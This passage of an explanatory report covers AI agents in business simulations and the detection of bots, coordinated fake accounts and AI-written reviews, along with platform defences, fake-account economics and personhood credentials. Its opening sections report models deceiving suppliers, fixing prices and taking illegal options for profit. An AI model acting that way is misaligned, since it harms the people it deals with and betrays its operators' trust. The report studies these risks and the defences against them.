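Researchers built most of these settings so that misconduct would be profitable. Byrd's market contained traders who were easy to fool, and Apollo put GPT-4 under pressure before offering it the tip. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues, 2026) went further by simulating businesses run by agents, many of which went bankrupt, and offering the struggling agents ways to recover the money, including activity on the dark web. The agents often chose harmful options, but most small businesses don't present their software with a list of illegal options.

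A model that recognises it is in a simulation may also treat lying as part of the game, as a poker player treats bluffing. Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench from its paper, so other recent models may have done so too without mentioning it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reasonably notes that the results don't prove Opus 5 would behave the same way in a live business.

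There is still little evidence from real businesses. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's office for about a month, with instructions to generate profits. It mistakenly told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist, which earned it nothing, and staff talked it into giving them discounts. That model was much weaker than today's, and its customers were colleagues having fun. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, current models start real online businesses. In the early results, no business had made more than four sales and all were losing money, so few customers could have been cheated.

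The objection weakens any estimate of how often agents will deceive people at work, but it is a weaker reason to dismiss the behaviour. The setting didn't force models to lie, since GPT-6 Astra earned the most without lying. Fable 5 can't have thought that the simulation made price-fixing acceptable, since it wrote the opposite before going ahead. The temptations in Vending-Bench are also ordinary. Real buyers negotiate with suppliers who can't see their other quotes, and real shops save money by ignoring requests for refunds.

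### What an initiator can foresee

An initiator should expect some models to make false claims when an agent's only measure of success is money, it can contact people who have no way of checking what it says, and false claims bring better prices. The initiator can't predict which supplier the agent will lie to, or on what day. The risk of such lies was much less obvious in February 2025, when the agent in the best-known test was more likely to panic than to cheat.

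An initiator who can foresee the problem can also reduce it. Byrd's program did not spoof when it could not place and cancel orders, and GPT-4 made fewer illegal trades when its instructions clearly ruled them out. Neither measure is reliable on its own, since El and Zou's models were also instructed to stay accurate. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) found that agents setting prices for competing firms soon charged more than the competitive price, and that small, harmless-looking changes to their instructions strongly affected how much more. An initiator may therefore encourage collusion without ever having thought about it.

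An agent's past record is a poor guide to its behavior once the model behind it changes. In Andon Labs' test, GPT-6 Astra never lied, but a simulated year with it cost $810 in fees, compared with $104 for GPT-6 Sol. A shop owner who switched to Sol to save money would have kept 93% of the profit, but the agent would have started lying to suppliers under the same instructions.

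## Detecting agents and coordinated accounts

Someone who suspects manipulation can ask whether a machine wrote a post, whether a machine runs the account, whether several accounts are working together, and who is behind them. The answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others:

| Case | Machine wrote the text | Machine runs the account | Accounts coordinate | Readers are misled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
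| Hotel guest who has ChatGPT write up notes on a real stay | Yes | No | No | No |
| Labelled bot that reposts a newspaper's headlines | No | Yes | No | No |
| Tenants' union whose members all post the same paragraph | Possibly | No | Yes | No |
| Property developer's employees posing as unconnected neighbours | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| AI swarm posing as residents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A tool that recognises AI-written text would flag the hotel guest and miss the developer's employees.

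Even if an account belongs to a real person, someone else may be posting from it. The Star's *Bluesky says Kremlin is hacking its platform to spread propaganda* (2026) describes a campaign that took over the accounts of journalists, professors, a pollster in Texas and an anime artist. Researchers at Clemson University linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency, a company in Moscow. Proof of personhood, a way for account holders to show that they are one real person, might not reveal that someone else had since taken over the account.

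### Whether a machine wrote the text

A detector's false-positive rate is the share of human texts it flags as AI-written, and its false-negative rate is the share of AI-written texts it misses.

The best detectors now make very few mistakes on long texts. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with Pangram, a commercial detector, on about 36,000 essays, news articles, stories and other documents. Pangram and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each recognised 97% of the texts that were entirely AI-written. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the paper also found that OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was about as accurate as Pangram for less than a tenth of the price.

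General-purpose models have quickly become better at judging who wrote a text. In the review experiment by Meng and colleagues, chatbots available in early 2025 did no better than guessing. Desai and colleagues tested models on a smaller sample of their documents and found that GPT-4o, released in 2024, judged who wrote the prose with 55% accuracy, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 94%. But these documents averaged 751 words, so the improvement may not fully carry over to a four-line product review.

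The best evidence on detecting AI-written reviews comes from *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025), which tested three commercial detectors and an open-source one. According to Chicago Booth, the business school where both researchers work, they used about 2,000 human passages, including consumer and restaurant reviews, and had four language models write similar ones. The Decoder reports that Pangram's error rates on short texts were generally below 1%, although it missed 2% of the restaurant reviews by one Google model. The other two commercial detectors, OriginalityAI and GPTZero, performed poorly on very short samples. Open-source detectors can be much worse, misclassifying up to 78% of human text as AI-written, according to BFI, the University of Chicago institute that published the study.

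A detector that wrongly flags none of *n* human texts could still plausibly have a false positive rate as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, 50 of them Reddit posts, and found no false positives, which is compatible with a rate of up to about 1.5%. Pangram's lack of false positives on 9,687 texts implies a rate below about 0.03% for texts of that kind.

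Detectors also disagree more on text from outside a benchmark. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared GPTZero with an earlier version of Pangram on 1,000 news articles, half of which Pangram had labelled AI-written. The two detectors disagreed on 118 articles, 108 of which Pangram had labelled AI-written and GPTZero labelled human-written. Nobody knew which articles were really AI-written, so the comparison can't show which detector was wrong.

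Part of the difficulty is deciding what counts as AI-written. The texts that Desai and colleagues counted as AI prose included human writing in which a model had changed about 2% of the words. Pangram applies a higher threshold. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested detectors on essays that applicants had submitted before ChatGPT existed, so nearly every flag was a mistake. GPTZero wrongly flagged few essays when only its confident "AI" labels counted, but about ten times as many when "mixed" and less confident labels also counted.

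### What a flag is worth

The chance that a flag is right depends on how common fakes are as well as on the detector. Suppose a website has 1,000,000 reviews, and a detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real ones:

| | If 5% are fake | If 0.5% are fake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fake reviews | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Fake reviews flagged | 45,000 | 4,500 |
| Real reviews flagged | 9,500 | 9,950 |
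| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 31% |

In general, if *p* is the share of reviews that are fake, *c* the share of fakes caught and *f* the false-positive rate, the share of flags that are right is

p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f).

If a detector catches 90% of fake reviews and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, a website where 0.5% of reviews are fake will delete more than two real reviews for every fake by removing everything flagged. Catching every fake would raise the share of correct flags only from 31% to 33%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.01%, while still catching 90% of fakes, would raise that share to 98%.

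An AI-text detector checks whether AI wrote a review, not whether the review is fake. Suppose 0.5% of a million reviews are fake, AI wrote all the fakes, and 5% of honest customers also used a chatbot to write their reviews. A detector that always identified authorship correctly would flag 5,000 fake reviews and 49,750 honest ones, so only about 9% of the flagged reviews would be fake. If people had written some of the fakes, the detector would miss those.

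### Whether a machine runs the account

Researchers found the first documented large group of ChatGPT-driven accounts through refusal messages that some of the accounts had posted. For *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when it refused a request. They found 9,112 accounts that had posted it and examined 100, of which about three quarters probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's answers. Several of the others linked to the same three suspicious websites. By following those links, the researchers found a group of 1,140 accounts, which they named "fox8" after one of the sites.

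Yang and Menczer then tried to find the same accounts without relying on the tweets that had accidentally exposed them. Botometer, a tool that used more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account to estimate whether it was a bot, recognised almost none of them. A text detector that OpenAI offered at the time worked better, distinguishing the fox8 accounts fairly well from an equal number of human ones. But it also labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts (41%) as bots. The researchers inspected the 250 accounts with the highest scores, and only a few looked suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the detector gave high scores even to "thank you" and "amen".

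The base rate explains part of this failure. Half the accounts in the first test were bots, but such bots were probably still rare on Twitter, so even a modest false-positive rate would have made most accusations wrong.

*TRACE-Bot* (2026) notes that most bot detectors rely heavily on language and become less accurate when a language model writes the posts. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) uses an account's history and behaviour instead. Its classifier was tested on 100 accounts from a public dataset and scored 16 of them above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The highest scores went to accounts with numbers in their names, hardly any followers and hardly any posts, but an abandoned human account can look the same. Nobody had established which of the 100 accounts were bots, so the test gives no false-positive rate.

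People are poor at spotting bots. La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, cite earlier studies in which usually fewer than half of the accounts people called bots were bots. Detection programs also often disagreed about the same accounts. The researchers analysed a five-day experiment on a private social network with 80 bots that learned to adapt. Combining participants' reports with software predictions detected bots better than either alone. Only 86 of the 225 people recruited took an active part, so the experiment is weak evidence of how well the public would detect bots.

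Public suspicion also seems to fall on the wrong accounts. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (2026) studied records of which accounts people had checked with Botometer. People mainly checked ordinary, established accounts that posted about politics in English, rather than newly created ones. The checked accounts later went quiet more often than comparable accounts. Some may have been bots that Twitter removed, but others may have been people who left after being accused of being bots.

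### Whether accounts are working together

Individually, the fox8 accounts looked human, but their connections to each other were unusual. They followed each other, and about 0.2% of all possible pairs were linked by a reply, compared with 0.016% in a group of other accounts that had posted about AI. Researchers can look for such patterns without knowing who wrote the posts.

The investigator first chooses which traces to compare, such as links, hashtags, reposts, wording or posting times, and records which accounts left each one. *Beyond Disinformation* (2026) describes this record as a network that connects accounts to content. The investigator then converts it into a network that connects accounts directly to each other, with stronger connections between accounts that behave more alike.

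*Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) lists several ways to score a pair of accounts, including Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of items both accounts used by the number that either used. If two accounts each posted ten links and six were the same, they posted 14 different links between them, and their score is 6 ÷ 14, or about 0.43.

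The score has to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, use

matches ÷ √(posts by the first account × posts by the second).

Two accounts with 40 posts each and eight matches score 8 ÷ 40 = 0.2. Two news outlets with 2,000 posts each might have 100 matches because they cover the same events, but they score 100 ÷ 2,000 = 0.05. When the researchers counted matches without dividing by the number of posts, ordinary news channels looked more suspicious than the campaigns.

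Once every pair has a score, an algorithm looks for clusters of strongly connected accounts. The investigator must then work out how much similarity would arise by chance. Two weeks contain 10,080 periods of two minutes. If two accounts each post in 100 of those periods and choose them at random, they should coincide about

100 × 100 ÷ 10,080 ≈ 1 time.

Unconnected people often post at the same time because they sleep at night and react to the same football match, so twenty coincidences are less surprising than they would be if people posted at random. A fair comparison therefore uses accounts in the same time zone that discuss the same subject. Coincidences also become more common as more accounts are compared. A thousand accounts form 499,500 pairs, so a coincidence with a one-in-a-thousand chance for any given pair will turn up about 500 times even if nobody is coordinating. Several traces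 together are much stronger evidence. For example, LKM's supposedly independent websites published almost identical articles within three minutes.

### How AI-written text changes the signals

If an AI model has phrased every post differently, a search for identical wording will find nothing, but a program can still compare the posts' meanings. A language model converts each post into a list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar numbers, even in different languages. DFRLab's *How Russian content sought to influence Armenia’s electoral information space* (2026) describes using this method to find text that appeared in both mainstream and pro-Russian outlets, including translations from Russian, and to record which group published it first.

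Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how well such methods work by adding invented campaigns to real data from up to 195 Telegram channels, which broadcast messages to subscribers. Each campaign had 5 to 20 channels, and a language model wrote their posts, including ordinary ones as cover. The claims were fictional, so the researchers weren't spreading rumours about anyone real. Unlike investigators of real campaigns, they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign.

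Methods that relied on identical text, shared links or close timing worked perfectly or almost perfectly when a campaign left that trace, and otherwise did little better than chance. Comparing meanings worked much more widely. It ranked nearly all the channels in the more active campaigns above the ordinary ones, even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English.

The method did much worse when the signal was faint. In the hardest case, an analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would usually have found no campaign channel among them. To catch eight of the ten campaign channels, the method also had to flag about 17% of the ordinary ones, which could be more than 30 channels. These mistakes were uneven:

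| Type of ordinary channel | Share wrongly flagged |
| --- | --- |
| Alternative geopolitics | 30% |
| Aggregators of open-source intelligence | 29% |
| Aligned with Iran | 27% |
| Pro-Russian | 16% |
| Palestinian or Arab | 2% |
| Israeli | 0% |

Some groups were small (there were only eight Israeli channels), so the exact percentages are unreliable. A method that compared words instead of meanings made the opposite mistake during the Iran–Israel war and flagged most of the Israeli channels. Ordinary channels were most likely to be flagged if they repeated the same agencies or each other. If a platform removed every flagged channel, it could silence one political side far more than another.

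Coordination still leaves traces when the wording varies. In a campaign that Orlando and colleagues simulated, posts were more alike in meaning when the agents knew who their teammates were. An account's age, its changing connections, and who published an idea first can also help reveal coordination. Such evidence matters because a successful campaign gets real people to repeat its message, and they can be mistaken for its members. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis ran campaigns in a fully simulated version of Telegram, some ordinary channels picked up the campaigns' claims, and a detector flagged many of those channels as members.

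In that simulation, every detector failed. One language model wrote the posts for all the ordinary channels, and the posts were so alike that the typical channel scored about 40 times higher for coordination than a real one. This makes simulations a poor way to test such detectors. It also suggests that if more people let the same few models write their posts, real communities could look coordinated.

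Even a perfect coordination detector could not tell a fake crowd from a real one. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) points out that coordinated patterns don't always come from manipulation. A tenants' union whose members post in coordination would score very highly, and the only way to clear it is to confirm that its members are real people who chose to post.

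### Market surveillance

Regulators who look for spoofing and wash trading also search for patterns that independent people would be unlikely to produce, but they have better data than social media investigators. A US broker has to verify a customer's identity before opening an account. Brokers and exchanges also report orders, changes and cancellations to a shared database called the Consolidated Audit Trail, which lets regulators link orders on different exchanges to the same customer. Stock market regulators can therefore often look up whether two accounts belong to one person, while a social media investigator may spend months trying to show it.

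In financial markets, it matters less whether a machine is acting, because automated trading is legal and very common. EU investment firms already have to report whether a person or an algorithm within the firm made the decision to trade. A customer's own AI agent might not appear in that report, though, because the broker may see only the customer's order.

Even with better data, suspicious trading patterns can have innocent explanations. Honest trading firms cancel huge numbers of orders, so searching only for cancelled orders would produce mostly false alarms. Victims of a WhatsApp investment club also buy the same share at the same time, because the organisers tell them to. Surveillance would correctly identify these buyers as coordinated, but they are the people being cheated.

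Identity checks also fail if someone trades through other people's accounts, as the SEC alleges the doctor in training did with his relatives' accounts. In crypto, one person can create many wallets without giving a name. The transactions are public, so anyone can look for suspicious patterns, but connecting a wallet to a person may require an exchange's records or an undercover operation like the FBI's.

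### Who is behind the accounts

Under NATO's framework for attributing information operations to Russia, investigators combine technical, behavioural and contextual evidence and state their confidence. Technical evidence might be several websites on one server. Behavioural evidence includes the way accounts repost each other, and contextual evidence includes whose interests the message serves. Contextual evidence is weak by itself, because people often agree with a foreign government without working for it.

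A claim about Russian bots in October 2026 shows how easily people skip these steps. Between 7 and 11 October, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres owned by the Russian technology company Yandex. Posts on X then claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party Alternative für Deutschland (AfD) and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most popular posts had 6.3 million views. DiResta (2026) reports in *The Russian Bots Went Silent. Or Did They?* that Ukraine's president was among those who promoted the theory.

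The chart that people cited most often was real, but according to Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations*, it showed automated traffic from Yandex's network, not activity by social media accounts. That traffic comes mostly from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, and the software went down with the data centres.

Graphika tested the claim by counting posts in communities it had already been tracking:

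| AfD-related communities | Sunday 4 October | Sunday 11 October |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Active accounts | 1,037 | 1,022 |
| Posts | 42,040 | 40,365 |

Posts fell by 4%. This was an ordinary change, since the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks. The most prolific accounts were still posting in every community the viral posts had mentioned. Activity fell more noticeably in Russian-speaking communities.

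Others reached similar conclusions. Vivdych (2026), in *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes*, reports that the monitoring company LetsData saw no break in the usual pattern of the Russia-linked networks it had already identified. Holnburger (2026), in *Sand im Getriebe der Desinfomaschine?*, an article for the German research institute CeMAS, also called the viral charts misleading, though he thought the attack might still have consequences.

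This is strong evidence against a mass disappearance, but these communities could still contain Russian-run accounts. A few dozen could vanish without visibly changing a total of 40,000 posts, and others may never have depended on Yandex. A large fall in posts wouldn't have proved Russian control, because people also post less when the news is quiet or the weather is good.

AI can partly help with attribution. When Desai and colleagues asked Claude Fable 5.2 which company's model had written a text, it was right for 99.8% of texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 35% of those from eight other developers. Knowing the developer might help investigators decide which company to ask for records, but it doesn't identify the user, and there may be no records if the model is free to download.

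Fable 5.2 could also identify human writers, naming the right username 31% of the time from a single Reddit comment without web access. This ability could help investigators connect a propagandist's accounts if the posts are written personally, but accuracy dropped on AI-written text. The same ability could help a government or a stalker unmask an anonymous critic.

### What outside researchers can see

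Platforms can see private data such as login records and device details, which often show whether accounts belong together. Outsiders usually have to work from public posts, and these have become harder to collect. Twitter ended free data access for researchers in 2023, and Yang and Menczer warned that it might become impossible to repeat their fox8 study or find similar networks. DiResta, quoted in Heer's *Evidence Does Not Show Decreased Russian Propaganda After Ukrainian Strikes* (2026), argues that reduced access and political hostility to disinformation research have made claims about online manipulation harder to investigate.

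Restricted data also affects detectors, because researchers often train and test them on accounts that a platform has already removed. A detector may therefore learn to find only the kinds of campaign the platform was already catching. Telegram doesn't publish its removals. NATO StratCom COE, a research centre on strategic communications, found that platforms' reporting remains inconsistent and that only TikTok had published detailed information on covert influence operations. X recently announced that it had investigated suspected Chinese accounts. In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta describes this as X's first public takedown in years.

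Platforms have some good reasons to limit access to their data, since data that exposes a fake network also exposes the habits of real people. As a compromise, the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks in the EU. But approval takes time, and some studies need data sooner. Graphika could test the Yandex claim within days only because it already had months of earlier data. A researcher who started collecting posts after the strikes would have had no normal Sunday to compare them with.

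## What platforms and AI developers do, and what the law requires of them

A platform can defeat a campaign without catching every fake account, as long as the accounts cost more than they earn. A fake account pays if

posts before removal × value per post > cost of the account.

Suppose an account costs $1 and each post is worth 5 cents to the person running it. The operator breaks even at 20 posts, losing 25 cents if the platform removes the account after 15 posts and making $1 if it removes the account after 40.

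A defence can therefore make accounts more expensive, remove them sooner or make each post worth less:

| Defence | What it changes | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phone or identity checks | Raises the cost of an account | Sellers pass the checks in bulk |
| Verified purchases | Raises the cost of each review | Sellers refund the reviewers |
| Posting limits for new accounts | Fewer posts before removal | Useless if the platform never finds the account |
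| Detection and suspension | Fewer posts before removal | Some suspended accounts belong to real people |
| Labels on automated accounts | Lowers the value of each post | Dishonest operators don't register |
| Ignoring suspicious votes when ranking posts | Lowers the value of each post | Depends on recognising the votes |

An account that posts ten times a day breaks even in two days. If the platform limits new accounts to one post a day, it has almost three weeks to find the account before the operator makes a profit. But an agent can wait at almost no cost, so the limit achieves little unless the platform uses the extra time to look for such accounts.

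If a person earning $3 an hour took two minutes to write each post, the writing alone would cost 10 cents, and a post worth 5 cents would lose money even on a free account. When a model writes the post for a fraction of a cent, whether the post makes a profit depends much more on the price of the account.

The value of a post is hard to know. Most of a campaign's posts may be worth nothing, while one that a politician repeats may be worth more than all the rest. A government may also keep paying for a campaign that loses money.

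### What a fake account costs

Most platforms send a code by text message to check that a new user has a phone. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell the codes to people who want fake accounts. *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from the University of Cambridge, describes an index of these prices, and *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025) is the research paper behind it. The index covers 197 countries and more than 500 platforms. The last column below shows how many posts worth 5 cents each would cover the average price in the year to July 2025:

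| Country | Average price of a verification | Posts needed to cover it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Japan | $4.93 | 99 |
| Australia | $3.24 | 65 |
| United States | $0.26 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | 2 |
| Russia | $0.08 | 2 |

Verifying an account with a Japanese or Australian phone number is expensive because SIM cards cost more in those countries and buyers have to show photo ID. This gives Japanese users only limited protection, because someone can register a Facebook account with a Russian number and use it to post about another country's election. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so a campaign has more reason to buy local numbers. In the month before 61 national elections, verification prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, but the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. Campaigns buying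 accounts would explain this pattern, although the buyers can't be identified from prices alone.

The researchers also tried to verify US Facebook accounts themselves. This worked 21% of the time with one large seller and over 90% of the time with another, mainly because platforms block numbers that don't come from a physical SIM card. If a buyer paid 26 cents per attempt and 21% of attempts succeeded, each working account would cost $1.24 and have to make 25 posts to earn that back. Blocking these numbers therefore raises costs for sellers of fake accounts without adding work for people with ordinary phones.

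Governments can raise the price too. In April 2025, the UK passed a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that sellers use. When Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers stopped offering Russian numbers but kept selling numbers from other countries.

### What Reddit did

Reddit uses all three kinds of defence. *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes checks at account creation, followed by language models that look for coordinated fakes. Reddit removes about 100,000 bot accounts a day, according to MediaPost's *AI Threatens Ad Quality, Rewrites The Internet*. It also cancels nearly 2 million inauthentic votes a day, according to PPC Land's *Reddit at 21 Huffman reveals 23 million spam views blocked daily*. Cancelling votes makes the fake accounts that Reddit hasn't removed less useful, because they can no longer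 push a post up the page.

The 23 million daily views in both headlines are a less informative figure. Hutchinson presents them as spam that Reddit is dealing with, while PPC Land presents them as views that Reddit prevented. Reddit also reports stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day. If the 23 million are the views these would have received, Reddit is assuming an average of about 920 views for each post or comment, though hardly anybody saw them. Its claim that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% in a year is more useful, but Reddit can only count the spam it recognises.

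Since 31 March 2026, Reddit accounts that use automation in permitted ways have had an "[App]" label on their profiles, according to Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026). Other accounts have to show that a human is present only if their behaviour looks automated, for instance if they post too fast. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* explains that Reddit prefers to check this with passkeys, which are login keys that a person unlocks on their own device, often with a fingerprint. A passkey doesn't reveal the person's name, but Reddit acknowledges that it only shows that "a human probably did something". Reddit could also use outside companies that check biometrics. Checking government ID is its last resort, though some countries require it.

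Reddit still lets people post AI-written text. Its checks would not have stopped the University of Zurich's persuasion experiment, because a researcher approved every comment and could have unlocked a passkey for each account.

### X's 200,000 accounts

On 27 August 2026, X announced that it had identified a suspected Chinese bot farm of about 200,000 accounts. About 200 of them had posted about AI and energy, for instance blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Axios reported the announcement under the headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), which implied a considerable effect. TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* reported that X had taken the farm down, but X said only that it suspends accounts that break its authenticity policy, and did not say how many of the 200,000 it had suspended.

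Darren Linvill, the Clemson researcher who studied the Cartier story, looked for the 200 accounts in an archive of suspended accounts. *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026) reports that he searched for an obscure hashtag visible in X's screenshots and found 90 posts, all from January. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it, and at least 59 accounts had received no engagement.

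Those accounts were a bad investment. X verifications cost about 10 cents on average, so three posts worth 5 cents each would barely have covered the price, and posts that nobody saw were worth nothing. X's routine defences seem to have stopped the accounts months before the announcement. The announcement had 3.2 million views by the start of September, so far more people heard about the accounts than saw them.

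Linvill's search covered only accounts that used one hashtag, so others among the 200 may have done better. X has not explained what the remaining 199,800 were doing. DiResta contrasts this with 2022, when Twitter gave researchers the posts of six Chinese and Iranian networks, so they could check that 84% of the 705,864 tweets had no likes. She still thinks X was right to remove the accounts, because a network that fails today can build credibility if a platform leaves it alone.

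DiResta also thinks X's accounts may overlap with a group that OpenAI had banned nearly three months earlier. OpenAI reported that ban in *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). Platforms used to exchange such findings routinely, but X had largely stopped taking part by early 2024.

### Meta and the review sites

In January 2025, Meta announced that it would stop paying outside fact-checkers in the US and rely on notes written by users instead. Indicator's *2025 the year tech embraced fakeness* treats the change as part of a wider retreat in which companies put business needs ahead of fighting manipulation.

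Meta kept removing fake accounts. In July 2025, it announced that in six months it had taken down about 10 million profiles impersonating popular Facebook creators and had acted against around 500,000 accounts for spam or fake engagement. It showed some of those accounts' comments to fewer people and stopped the accounts from earning money. A company can drop fact-checking and still enforce rules on fake accounts, because fact-checkers judge whether a claim is true, while those rules concern who is making it.

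Review sites can also punish the business that benefits. This is harder to evade than an account ban, because a restaurant can't change its name and address as easily as a reviewer can open a new account. In January 2025, Google promised the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) that it would put warnings on the profiles of British businesses caught boosting their ratings with fake reviews, and delete the worst offenders' reviews for six months or more. Amazon made similar promises in June, including bans for sellers. These penalties could cost a business far more than the fake reviews did, but they also give competitors a reason to buy obviously fake positive reviews for the business and then report them.

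### Whether platforms profit from fake engagement

Schroeder and colleagues argue that platforms have only a weak incentive to look for fake accounts, because the accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Users also can't punish a platform for bots they don't notice.

The best evidence that platforms can profit from deception comes from advertising. In November 2025, Reuters reported on internal documents in which Meta estimated that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from adverts for scams and banned goods. Meta called the estimate rough and too broad. It reportedly blocked suspicious advertisers only when it was at least 95% certain of fraud. The documents don't show that Meta protects bots, because scam adverts bring in money directly and a fake account that praises a politician may bring in none.

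Fake accounts can also cost a platform money. Advertisers want to reach people who can buy things, and Reddit's deals to supply AI companies with training data depend on people having written the posts. Schroeder and colleagues expect platforms to act once users start leaving, but only enough to keep them. In *Economics of Social Media Fake Accounts*, Huang and Liu (2025) also assume that a platform decides how much effort to put into fighting fakes with its profits in mind. Their model is about influencers who buy followers to appear more popular.

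One remedy is to exclude fake engagement from rankings and from the revenue that platforms share with creators. Schroeder and colleagues also want platforms to publish independently audited figures for bot traffic. MediaPost notes that Reddit's announcement about bots didn't estimate how many adverts had been shown to them.

### The Sybil problem

All these defences would be easier if each person could have only one account. The computer scientist John Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) why that limit is difficult to enforce in a network with no central authority.

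Suppose a forum requires anyone opening an account to solve a puzzle that takes an old phone one minute. Someone with a computer 1,000 times as fast can open 1,000 accounts in that minute. If the puzzles for different accounts don't all have to be solved in the same minute, even someone with the old phone can open any number of accounts, one after another.

The forum might instead admit anyone whom three existing members vouch for. But a person who already controls three accounts can use them to vouch for more. Douceur concluded that without a central authority to certify identities, one person can always pose as many people, except under unrealistic conditions. A phone check relies on such an authority, the phone company that issues the numbers, but the company will sell one person as many numbers as they can afford.

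### Proof of personhood

In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig, Shrey Jain and colleagues propose a way for people to prove to websites that they are human. Under their design, an issuer gives each person at most one credential, and neither the issuer nor the websites can use it to trace what that person does online.

Suppose Ana wants to join a local forum. She first goes to an issuer, such as a government office, which checks that she is a real person who hasn't already received a credential. Her phone creates a secret number, and the issuer certifies it without seeing it. When she joins the forum, the phone calculates

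code = f(secret number, name of the forum),

where *f* is a function that nobody can practically run backwards. The phone sends this code with a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that the code comes from a certified secret number but doesn't reveal which one.

If Ana tries to open a second account, her phone produces the same code and the forum refuses. A newspaper's website has a different name, so it receives a different code, and the two sites can't tell that they share a user. Adler and colleagues prefer several issuers, so that people have a choice. With five issuers, Ana might get five credentials and five accounts, but an agent still couldn't open 5,000 accounts for her.

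Some people could not get a credential. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no identity documents. Refugees may have lost theirs, and a government may refuse to issue documents to a minority it mistreats. If important websites required a credential, these people could not take part in discussions there.

Biometric systems don't require documents but raise fears of surveillance. World ID, which Reddit mentions as an example of a suitable service, scans people's irises. In May 2025, Kenya's High Court ordered the company behind it to delete biometric data it had collected from Kenyans. The cryptography can prevent websites from tracking Ana, but the issuer still knows that she has a credential. A government that controlled the only accepted issuer could silence a critic by cancelling their credential.

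People could also rent their credentials to someone else's agent. If a student charges $20 a month and each post is worth 5 cents, the agent has to make 400 posts a month to cover the rent. Two posts would cover a 10-cent phone verification. A campaign with 1,000 personas would have to pay 1,000 people a total of $20,000 a month, and any of them could go to a journalist. People who rent out their credential for a platform also can't use it for an account of their own there, which should push the price up.

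That would ruin most commercial spammers, but a government could afford it. The Chinese police operation described earlier employed hundreds of staff. The Amazon reviewers in the Facebook groups were effectively renting out trusted accounts in return for free products, and thieves can also take over credentialed accounts. Schroeder and colleagues suggest rechecking people periodically, which would make stolen accounts less useful but add to the burden on everyone else.

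Some people will also let their own agents post for them without meaning to deceive anyone. A credential then shows that a real person is behind the account, but not that a person wrote the post.

### How honest agents can identify themselves

Websites that block bots may also block honest agents. Web Bot Auth, a technical standard still in development, addresses this by letting websites verify which company runs an agent. The company creates a pair of cryptographic keys and publishes one of them. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the website checks the signature with the published one. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in a similar way in 2025.

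The signature proves which company's system sent a request, but not who asked for it. If the bakery owner had such an agent write five reviews as five customers, all five would carry a valid signature. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each running agent its own identifier, linked to information such as its past incidents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) would also attach a record of which person authorised the agent and what it may do. With that record, a review site could see that all five reviews came from the bakery owner.

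A dishonest operator will leave the signature off and have the agent pose as a person using a browser. Signatures therefore help most if websites give signed agents more access and treat unsigned automation with suspicion. This could disadvantage small developers and people who use unusual browsers for privacy, and it would give considerable power to whoever decides which signatures to trust.

### Refusals and monitoring by AI developers

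A campaign that uses a commercial model also needs an account with the model's developer, which may see the work before any of it is published. Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests and use automated systems and investigators to look for harmful patterns across an account's activity.

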